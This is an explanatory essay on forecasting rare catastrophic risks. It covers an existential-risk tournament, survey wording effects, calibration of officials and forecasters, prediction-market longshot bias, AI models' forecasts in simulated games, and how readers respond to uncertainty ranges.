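The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The economist Matt Clancy gave this pattern as one reason for trusting the superforecasters over the experts when he chose a figure for his study *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). It is fairly weak evidence, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone whose own forecast is near the middle of the group will therefore predict the others' forecasts easily,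 whether or not those forecasts are accurate.

### The medians

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for AI, nuclear war and disease, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
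| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural or engineered diseases | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to less than 0.5%, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. Medians don't have to add up, and the total also covers causes the forecasters weren't asked about separately. Still, the gap leaves about as much risk for all other causes as for the named ones combined.

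The disease row has the least evidence behind it. The organisers kept these questions out of the debates because they feared that discussion would produce dangerous ideas, and asked them in separate surveys before and after. Only seven biorisk experts answered the second survey. Their median is 84 times the superforecasters', yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their totals to their estimates for each route, or that the experts may have had in mind a route that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

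The teams reasoned about natural pandemics much as Samotsvety did. Most found that diseases killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had a base rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. The groups' median forecasts were lower because forecasters expected vaccines and better medicine to help.

The two groups agreed almost exactly about non-human causes, where there is a physical record to start from, but their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right. A 0.004% chance by 2100 implies an extinction roughly every two million years, whereas a 10 km asteroid hits Earth only every few hundred million years. Other natural disasters, such as supervolcanoes, would have to account for nearly all of the 0.004%.

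People who gave high probabilities to one danger tended to do the same for the others. Karger thinks this may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, a belief that AI would make wars and engineered diseases more likely, or just optimism and pessimism. He doesn't think the data can separate these explanations.

### What the confidence intervals measure

The institute published a 95% confidence interval with each median. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval was about twice the lower end. That interval describes uncertainty about the group's median forecast, so it does not mean that superforecasters know the risk to within a factor of two.

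The interval measures how far the group's median might have moved if the institute had recruited different people of the same kind. When 89 forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 45th, and a standard 95% interval for it runs from about the 36th to the 54th. The interval would be the same even if the 35 lowest forecasts were all one in a billion and the 35 highest were all 50%. Rounding narrows it further, because many people near the middle write the same number. Recruiting four times as many people would roughly halve its width, even if nobody learned anything new about extinction.

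The interval also doesn't show how unsure any one participant was, since each gave a single number for each question. Those numbers are spread far more widely than the interval. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the individual forecasts, found that all five people who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero were superforecasters, as were six of the seven who gave zero for extinction by AI. The analysis had to leave the zeros out of some of its averages. These forecasters, who had excellent records on ordinary questions, had either ruled extinction out or rounded very small numbers down.

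### Four months of argument

The debates changed few minds. Forecasts moved most on AI, where the experts' median probability of extinction fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight on this convergence because AI was in the news at the time and participants who had read each other's arguments were no longer independent.

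The quality of the debate varied. In some exchanges, one participant pointed out a fact to another, who then updated their view. In others, an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for comments. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

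Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the persistent disagreement. People who weigh evidence impartially should have moved towards each other, but people who look for support for their existing views may not, especially on questions so distant that they won't be shown to be wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

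Forecasters still disagreed after engaging closely with each other's arguments. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, whose median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1% respectively. Over eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project, the groups largely came to understand each other's arguments, but the gap between their forecasts hardly changed. The organisers also asked how each side would update if certain events happened by 2030, and the most informative question was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point. A good part of the disagreement was about timing, as the groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over that period, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance.

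Averaging the two groups' forecasts would hide this disagreement. Karger would rather people test a decision with each group's forecasts to see whether the answer changes. When Clancy studied whether faster science does more good than harm, his answer depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also ran the survey of 912 college graduates that titotal cited to show how much wording can change an answer. The results raise doubts about every number in the table. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median chances of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

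The institute then questioned the same pool of people using a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million.

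The format and the examples changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. A follow-up removed the rarest examples and found that several people were choosing the lowest probability on whatever list they saw. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything there. Percentages probably push estimates up, because someone who means "very unlikely" will often write 1% or 2%. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Percentages don't produce stable answers either. Earlier polling by Rethink Priorities (2024) found that Americans' median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

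The lower figure looks too small. Based on the fireball record, the chance that a 10 km asteroid hits the Earth by 2100 is about 1 in 7 million, twice the survey's median for extinction from all causes. Some people would probably survive such an impact, but the survey's figure also includes the risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other cause.

Examples of other risks can help people who know how the event compares with them. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether extinction is more or less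 likely than death by lightning, so the same example may just move people's estimates towards 1 in 300,000.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. The effect would probably be smaller for them, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts already had settled views. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would cut a forecast 750-fold, turning the superforecasters' 1% into 1 in 75,000.

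By then Pavel Atanasov, one of Karger's co-authors, was leading an experiment that used events with known frequencies to test ways of asking about low probabilities. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others. In 2025 the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Thirty-eight answers

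By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

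Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule would also score well on pandemics in most years, but it would never predict one.

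The biggest misses were on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
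| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Even good forecasters will sometimes see an event they put at 2.3% happen, so the olympiad result alone proves little. Four such surprises are stronger evidence of poor forecasting. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But they weren't independent, because the same wave of AI progress led to all four. It is fairer to count them as one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, and the superforecasters' mistake was larger than the experts'.

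The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but only their AI forecasts were more accurate.

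The organisers had hoped to use the early results to judge whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and compared the groups' forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero.

Karger had expected something like this. People who disagreed strongly about 2100 had given similar forecasts for the next few years, so the early answers couldn't favour either side by much. Accuracy is also hard to measure with 38 questions, several of which depended on the same trend. Accuracy could therefore be linked to views on extinction without the link showing up in these results. But the record so far gives no reason to prefer 1% to 6%, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare catastrophes.

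There is a little evidence from longer forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject. These forecasts covered slow changes that were already visible, which are easier to forecast than a disaster with no precedent.

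### An outbreak in 2028

In 2026 the institute published a study of a much nearer-term risk, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. A nonprofit called Active Site had run a randomised trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, partly to test whether AI chatbots would help them. Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

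Most forecasters overestimated the novices. The median forecast was that 12% would finish the three main tasks with only the internet, and 27% with chatbots as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

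That range is wide enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a government could prevent the outbreak for $1 billion and values the loss at $1 trillion. The expected loss is $3 billion at the median, $10 billion at the upper quartile and $50 million at the lower quartile, so the programme is worth funding in the first two cases but not the third.

Restricting the panel to the 15 people who had predicted the trial best did little to narrow the range of forecasts for the outbreak. Their median was 0.18%, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%, a 70-fold difference between the quartiles. Their estimates were somewhat lower than the full panel's, but with 15 people the difference could easily be luck.

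Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and having seen each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave estimates for the case where a later trial found that chatbots raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, and the median for that case was 0.7%. This conditional forecast is useful to a government because another trial can measure the success rate.

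The forecasts were also much closer together the second time. The panel had received the results and the other forecasts at the same time, so the study can't show whether the results persuaded people or they simply moved towards the group.

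## Records with enough rare events to check

Too few of the tournament's questions have resolved so far to show whose small probabilities deserve trust. Larger records exist for events that would not threaten civilisation, and they show how often supposedly unlikely things happen. Volunteers have made nearly a million forecasts about world politics, traders have bought huge numbers of contracts that pay out only if something unlikely happens, and AI models have forecast disasters in simulated cities that researchers can replay a thousand times.

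### Nearly certain and wrong

The most encouraging record is Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016), which found that users of the forecasting site were well calibrated, "especially for low probabilities". At high probabilities they did worse, and events happened less often than they predicted. But many users answer the same question, so the 20,000 predictions cover far fewer events, too few to test a forecast of 0.1%.

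The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the tournaments for the US intelligence agencies, did less well. When its volunteers gave an outcome a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. The 5% chance they gave to it not happening therefore came true about 15% of the time, three times as often as they expected. This fits the earlier finding from the same tournaments that many people who wrote 1% would have done better to write 7%.

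Those figures appear in a study of people who judge threats for a living. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman, who also led the 2018 study of rounding, analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Participants attended one of four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023, and each rated 30 to 40 statements by the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, so the colleges could give participants their results immediately. Only 2,546 of the estimates were forecasts, and participants were even more overconfident on those.

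| Stated probability | True, Good Judgment volunteers | True, national security officials | True, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| 95% | 85% | 62% | 55% |

The online workers were 775 people who answered the same survey as one of the college classes. The officials did only slightly better than the online workers and much worse than the volunteers, although the volunteers answered different questions.

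Statements that officials rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Officials gave 6,835 answers of 0% or 100%, and more than a quarter of those were wrong. The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain every time.

The officials also leaned towards believing whichever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If so, asking only for the chance of a disaster would push the answer up,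 and forecasters could guard against this by also estimating the chance of no disaster.

Some officials gave probabilities in words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The 12% result would count as accurate on the seven-step scale that uses "remote" for anything up to 14%.

Friedman also tested a lesson that took about two minutes. Before the survey, 689 randomly selected officials read that earlier classes had been badly overconfident, saw a graph of the errors, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not get the lesson. About nine tenths of the improvement came from more cautious answers. The officials who got the lesson still did worse than someone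 who always says 50%.

Friedman advises officials to give outcomes they think unlikely a probability closer to 40% than to 10%. That is good advice for surveys in which many of the statements are true, but it would be bad advice for a solar storm or an alien invasion. For those, a cautious forecaster should move towards the base rate, if there is one, rather than towards 50%.

### Cheap contracts

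Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people often read a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance. Gamblers tend to overpay for longshots and underpay for favourites, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. If prediction markets have the same bias, their prices will overstate the chances of rare events.

The largest test is *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket. People who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those who paid 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents.

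The size of the bias depends on how the researchers count. The table's last column converts each result into a win rate for 5-cent contracts, ignoring fees and assuming the same return at every price under 10 cents.

| What counts equally | Return per dollar on contracts under 10 cents | Implied frequency for a 5-cent contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3 cents | 4.0% |
| Each contract | −6.3 cents | 4.7% |
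| Each event, with related contracts grouped | +4.1 cents | 5.2% |

An election with 20 candidates can produce 20 contracts, most of them cheap, and only one can win. If each contract counts equally, that election has 20 times the weight of an event with a single contract. When the researchers grouped related contracts, the bias changed direction, so even with hundreds of millions of trades, it's unclear whether the typical cheap contract is overpriced. The usual long-shot bias held up in cryptocurrency and politics but was absent in sports. The tenth of accounts most prone to buying long shots made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases but earned about the same as everyone else, so they don't seem to be unusually bad at choosing contracts.

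In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a federally licensed American prediction market, and found that low-priced contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. In a summary of the study, they report very large average losses on contracts under 10 cents.

Part of such a loss can come from fees. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan shows that fees create a form of the bias even in a model where prices would otherwise equal the true probabilities. If a market charges a fee of 1 cent per contract, someone who buys a 5-cent contract with a true 5% chance of paying $1 spends 6 cents to get back 5 on average, a loss of 17%. Someone who buys a 95-cent contract with a true 95% chance loses only 1%. So buyers of cheap contracts can lose heavily even when the price is an accurate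 forecast.

Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is slightly too high. Someone who thinks a 1-cent contract is worthless can bet against it, but has to put up 99 cents to earn 1 cent. If the contract runs for several years, a savings account would probably pay more. A market price of 1% for a distant catastrophe is therefore closer to an upper bound on the probability than to a forecast.

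Researchers also have to choose when to read the price. On Kalshi, prices became more accurate as markets neared closing. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reads each Manifold price three days after the market opens, halfway through, and three days before the end. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) examines the same problem for weather contracts, which have larger calibration errors than Polymarket's other main categories. Traders might overpay for unlikely weather while the forecast is still uncertain, or become too sure of the favourite once the result seems nearly known. Both mistakes make prices inaccurate, but only the first overprices a rare event.

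A price that is 25% too high is a small error compared with the 400,000-fold spread among forecasters' estimates of the chance of an alien invasion. But the Polymarket results group together all contracts priced under 10 cents, so they don't show whether prices of a tenth of a cent are also roughly right.

People and machines have trouble improving on these prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI forecasting. Half of the test's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the market price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 423,396 forecasts on these questions with the market's forecasts. Of 527 entries, nearly all from AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market.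 None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested.

On average, the entries did worst against the market on the half of market questions priced within five points of 0% or 100%, and came closest to it on questions priced near 50%. The test uses the Brier score, so it is a weak check on very small probabilities. Still, a forecaster who sees a market price of 2% should have a specific reason to depart from it.

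### A city replayed a thousand times

Outside a simulation, nobody learns what an event's true chance was. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using computer games. One was Micropolis, the open-source version of SimCity (1989), which simulates a city's traffic, crime, pollution and population, along with random disasters such as plane crashes.

The researchers ran 15 cities without a player and paused each one twice, after 20 and 30 game years. From each pause they ran the city forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 15 of the 1,000 runs, they took its probability to be 1.5%. They then gave 24 AI models a written report on each city, including its history so far, and asked for the chances of various events over the next three to ten game years.

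Of the 3,000 questions, 940 concerned events that happened in at least one run but in no more than 5% of runs. Their true probabilities averaged 1.5%. Every model's average forecast was too high, between 5% and 30%.

Lee and colleagues scored these forecasts by how much worse they were than the true probabilities on the logarithmic score. Zero is perfect.

| Forecast | Score on the 940 rare-event questions |
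|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.5, the best model | 0.048 |
| Base rate from the other cities | 0.124 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, the worst model | 0.599 |

No model beat the constant 5% forecast, but it had an unfair advantage because whoever chose 5% knew that every answer lay between 0% and 5%. The base rate doesn't use that information, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. More capable models generally overestimated the rare events by less.

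The models did worse in FreeCiv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Their average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average was 2%, and only nine models beat the base rate.

### Sorting questions by their answers

A test like this can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimates look too high, because the researchers picked the questions by their true probabilities. For example, 900 of 1,000 possible events might have a 1% chance of happening and the other 100 a 50% chance. A forecaster reads reports that identify the right group nine times out of ten.

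Based on the reports, 820 events fall in the low group, but 10 of them really have a 50% chance, so the group's average chance is 1.6%. Another 180 events fall in the high group, but half of them really have a 1% chance, so the average there is 25.5%. A forecaster who states 1.6% for the first group and 25.5% for the second is perfectly calibrated.

Now a researcher selects only the 900 events with a true chance of 1%. The forecaster gave 1.6% to nine tenths of them and 25.5% to the rest, for an average of 4%, which looks four times too high. On the score in the table above, this forecaster would get 0.038, worse than the 0.036 for someone who always says 5%. The forecasts are still sound given the forecaster's imperfect information.

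Forecasts come out too low when researchers choose questions with higher true probabilities and then look at the lowest forecasts. Lee and colleagues picked 750 FreeCiv questions whose true chances were spread between 5% and 95%. The same models whose forecasts were much too high on rare events gave 3,189 forecasts below 10% on these questions. Those forecasts averaged 4.9%, while the true probabilities averaged 43.6%.

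This also helps explain why Friedman's officials seem to have the opposite fault from the AI models. He grouped answers by the probability the officials gave and found that their low probabilities were too low. Lee and colleagues grouped questions by the true answer and found that the forecasts were too high. Forecasts that only loosely follow the truth will produce both results. To find out whether someone overstates rare events, a researcher needs questions chosen before anyone knows the answers and must group them by the stated forecast.

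The choice of questions can't explain all of the models' error, though. The researchers gave eight of the models the same questions about five cities, but varied the number of questions in each prompt. On average, the forecasts for rare events were too high by 15.1 percentage points with one question per prompt, 9.6 points with four, and 7.2 points with 50. The true probabilities were the same each time, so about half of the 15.1-point error came from asking one question at a time.

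Some of the models seem to have copied an example. The instructions illustrated the answer format with 0.65 and 0.03, and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions it saw one at a time. Leaving out every answer of 0.65 reduced the average error score for single questions from 0.241 to 0.208, still well above the 0.100 for prompts with 50 questions. Examples may have affected the college graduates in a similar way when they estimated the chance of extinction after seeing a list of rare events.

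Other features of the test may also have raised the forecasts. The models ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, which may have mattered. With more reasoning, five of seven models improved on 200 FreeCiv questions, but these were not rare-event questions, and all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The Micropolis prompt also mentioned the Brier score, under which forecasting 5% when the true probability is 1.5% worsens the expected score by only about 0.001. Some of the error was unavoidable because the models saw only a written summary, while the true probabilities depended on everything in the game's memory.

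The method is also limited for very small probabilities. The researchers left out 826 questions on events that never happened in 1,000 runs, though such events could still have chances of up to about 0.3%. They can use the simulation to check whether a model distinguishes 1% from 5%, but checking whether it distinguishes 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take millions of runs per city. One Micropolis run takes about a tenth of a second, so a million would take a little over a day on one processor core, which is feasible. No one can do the same for pandemics, because a simulated pandemic is only as realistic as its model of the disease.

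### Intervals that miss

Lee and colleagues also used FreeCiv to test intervals for quantities, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture. They paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times up to turn 210. They asked each model for the 5th and 95th percentiles of 300 quantities, which together make a 90% interval for each quantity. The intervals contained 22% of outcomes for the worst model and 77% for the best.

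An interval can miss because it is too narrow or in the wrong place, and the models' intervals were often too low. Most quantities grow quickly after turn 60, and hardly any cities had been captured by then for the models to learn from. Outcomes should exceed a correct 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time, but in forecasts 150 turns ahead they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time. A simple forecast that added the changes seen in the other games to the current value beat every model.

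The researchers found the same fault with a real disease. They gave 28 models weekly counts of measles cases in American states from 1,339 seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead, the actual counts were above the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. Part of this comes from selection again, because the researchers used only large outbreaks and started each forecast before the peak. A forecaster in 1935 wouldn't have known that an outbreak was going to be large. But the 75th percentile was too low in all 28 models, and guessing too low is the more harmful error for anyone planning hospital beds.

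People's judgements have a similar weakness. Of the statements that Friedman's officials gave a 90% chance, only 57% were true. Several of the statements were about quantities, such as whether NATO had more than 15,000 troops in Afghanistan. The comparison is indirect, because someone else chose the thresholds the officials judged, but 57% is well inside the range of the AI models' results.

If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth only 57% of the time, they need to be about twice as wide. If they contain it 22% of the time, they need to be about six times as wide. These rough figures assume that the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and that the intervals are centred in the right place.

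Ranges for death tolls should be widened on a scale of powers of ten. Suppose a forecaster with the officials' record says that a new disease would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, with a best guess of one million. Doubling the width on that scale gives a range of 10,000 to 100 million. The best guess stays the same, but the upper end is ten times as high.

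## What readers and decision-makers do with numbers and ranges

A range of 10,000 to 100 million deaths may be an honest forecast, but officials often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit so much uncertainty. Readers might also misjudge the range, or notice only the end that suits them. Psychologists have tested whether these problems occur, but rarely with events as improbable as an alien invasion.

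### Does a range cost trust?

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text containing one figure: unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings.

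| What people saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague warning lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. The range lowered it by 0.17, which could be due to chance, and made no difference to trust in the writers.

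In a second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, and people thought the number about equally uncertain each time. They seem to have noticed the range without judging its width, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. That would be a problem for Samotsvety's table, where one range covers a factor of three and another a factor of 400,000.

The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* reports on four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. The researchers got the best results when they called a figure an estimate and gave its range beside it.

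These were all facts about the past or present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. A vague warning about uncertainty reduced trust in both. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, a range had a similarly small effect on trust in projections of future deaths.

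Kerr and colleagues, however, cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number.

Experiments have rarely tested probabilities under 1%. The smallest percentage in the hospital text was 10%, so the results can't show how people would respond to "1 in 740,000, with forecasts from 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1,000". The wording would probably matter a lot, as it did when college graduates estimated the chance of extinction.

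### Filling in the range

A range doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which people made very different assumptions about which ones are, whether the range described an outcome or a probability.

For a natural pandemic, how a reader averages the range hardly matters. A reader who treats every value from 10% to 30% as equally likely gets an average of 20%, and one who takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale gets 17%. For the alien range, the same two methods give 0.05% and 0.00016%, which differ by a factor of more than 300. The $100 million programme described earlier breaks even at 0.001%, so the first reader would fund it and the second wouldn't.

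Readers' politics also affect how they interpret a range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann and others, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought likely, even after accounting for skill with numbers and general reasoning ability. The topics included climate change and American gun laws, according to van der Bles and colleagues. The effect was weaker when the researchers made clear how to read the range correctly. A forecaster could do the same in a few words, such as "the middle of this range is much likelier than the ends".

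Journalists sometimes report only one end of a range. In August 2023 the British government published a register of national risks that put the chance of a pandemic between 5% and 25%. The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023) gave both figures, but *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic* (Walters, 2023) gave only the upper one.

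In June 2026, two news reports gave different odds of a pandemic after the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first assessment of health risks. Pulse's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats* put the chance at 5% to 25%, while Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, put it above 25%. Pulse's figure matches the national risk register, which uses the same influenza scenario as UKHSA. Le Net's figure probably comes from a sentence in which UKHSA gave the range of likelihoods for all its respiratory risks, from "1 to 5%" up to "over 25%".

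Ranges may also protect forecasters from blame. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave people mock intelligence reports with either a single probability or a range. Looking back after the event, people tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the report had used a range. Agencies therefore have a reason to publish ranges regardless of their quality. In one of the studies, people found a range more useful when the probability was higher and a single number more useful when it was lower. If that preference extends to very small probabilities, readers will most want a single number in cases like alien invasion, where that number depends most on the method of averaging.

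### How officials act on a number

In survey experiments on national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*) found that people who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Analysts often avoid numbers because they fear the opposite effect, that a precise figure will make leaders reckless.

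This result is harder to apply to tail risks. In national security, the risky action is usually something like a military operation, and caution means holding back. When preparing for a pandemic, buying a stockpile is the cautious choice, but to a finance minister, not spending the money is also cautious. The experiments can't show which kind of caution a number would encourage.

The same study found that when professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly those who were already poor at the task. So it may be best to give officials numbers from well-tested forecasters instead of asking them to estimate their own. Training might help, though Friedman's later two-minute lesson reduced overconfidence only slightly.

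### Britain's five bands

Governments usually put each risk into one of a few fixed bands, and rarely publish a single number or a forecaster's own range. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), for example, uses five likelihood scores, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains.

| Score | Chance of the scenario happening at least once |
|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% |
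| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 1 | under 0.2% |

The register assesses likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for attacks. It gives a pandemic, including one from an unknown "disease X", a likelihood score of 4 and the top impact score, "catastrophic". UKHSA declined to score an entirely hypothetical disease because it didn't think its method suited one.

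Samotsvety's forecasts fall within the pandemic band. A 22% chance in ten years is about 12% in five, and the lowest and highest of the six forecasts become 5.1% and 16%. But the two estimates are for different pandemics. According to a UK government policy paper, in the 2025 register's scenario half the population falls ill and 840,000 people die if nobody takes measures against it. If the same share of the world's population died, that would be about 100 million deaths, a hundred times Samotsvety's threshold. Either the government is much more pessimistic than Samotsvety, or its percentage is really the chance of some serious pandemic, not of that scenario.

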